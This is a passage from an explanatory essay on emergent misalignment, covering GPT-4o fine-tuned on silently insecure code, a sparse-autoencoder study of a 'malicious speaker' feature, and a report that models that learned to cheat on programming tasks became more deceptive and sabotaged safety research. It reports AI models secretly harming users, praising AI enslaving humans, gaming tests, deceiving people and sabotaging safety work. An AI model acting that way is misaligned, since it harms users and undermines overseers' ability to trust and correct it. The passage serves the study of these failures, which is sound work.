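With CoinRun, training produced a goal that was too crude. Jan Betley and colleagues found a different failure in February 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, praising the idea of AI enslaving humans and giving dangerous advice. It gave such answers to selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers named this "emergent misalignment", meaning that nobody had trained the wider misbehaviour directly.

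A control experiment suggests that the model misbehaved because the assistant in the first set of examples was secretly harming its user, not because of the flawed code alone. In another set, the assistant wrote the same kind of flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not make the model misbehave elsewhere.

Later that year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause inside the model. They found a feature that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model give fewer of them. Training the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. The flawed code therefore probably strengthened a concept the model already had, roughly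 that of a malicious speaker.

The examples fit more than one generalisation, and the model's inductive bias influenced which it learned, as Yudkowsky's argument would predict. "Write insecure code" would have covered all the examples, but the model at least partly learned the broader "be the kind of assistant that harms people". A person would understand this broader generalisation, since someone who secretly sabotages customers' software may well be untrustworthy in other matters, so it is very different from an arbitrary rule drawn from an enormous space of concepts.

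A broad concept of good conduct could be useful for the same reason. If a few thousand examples of one kind of harm can make a model worse in many areas, examples of decent behaviour may also improve how it acts in cases its designers did not think of. But it is hard to know which concept a set of examples will strengthen. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. When told that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the models still cheated but mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour.
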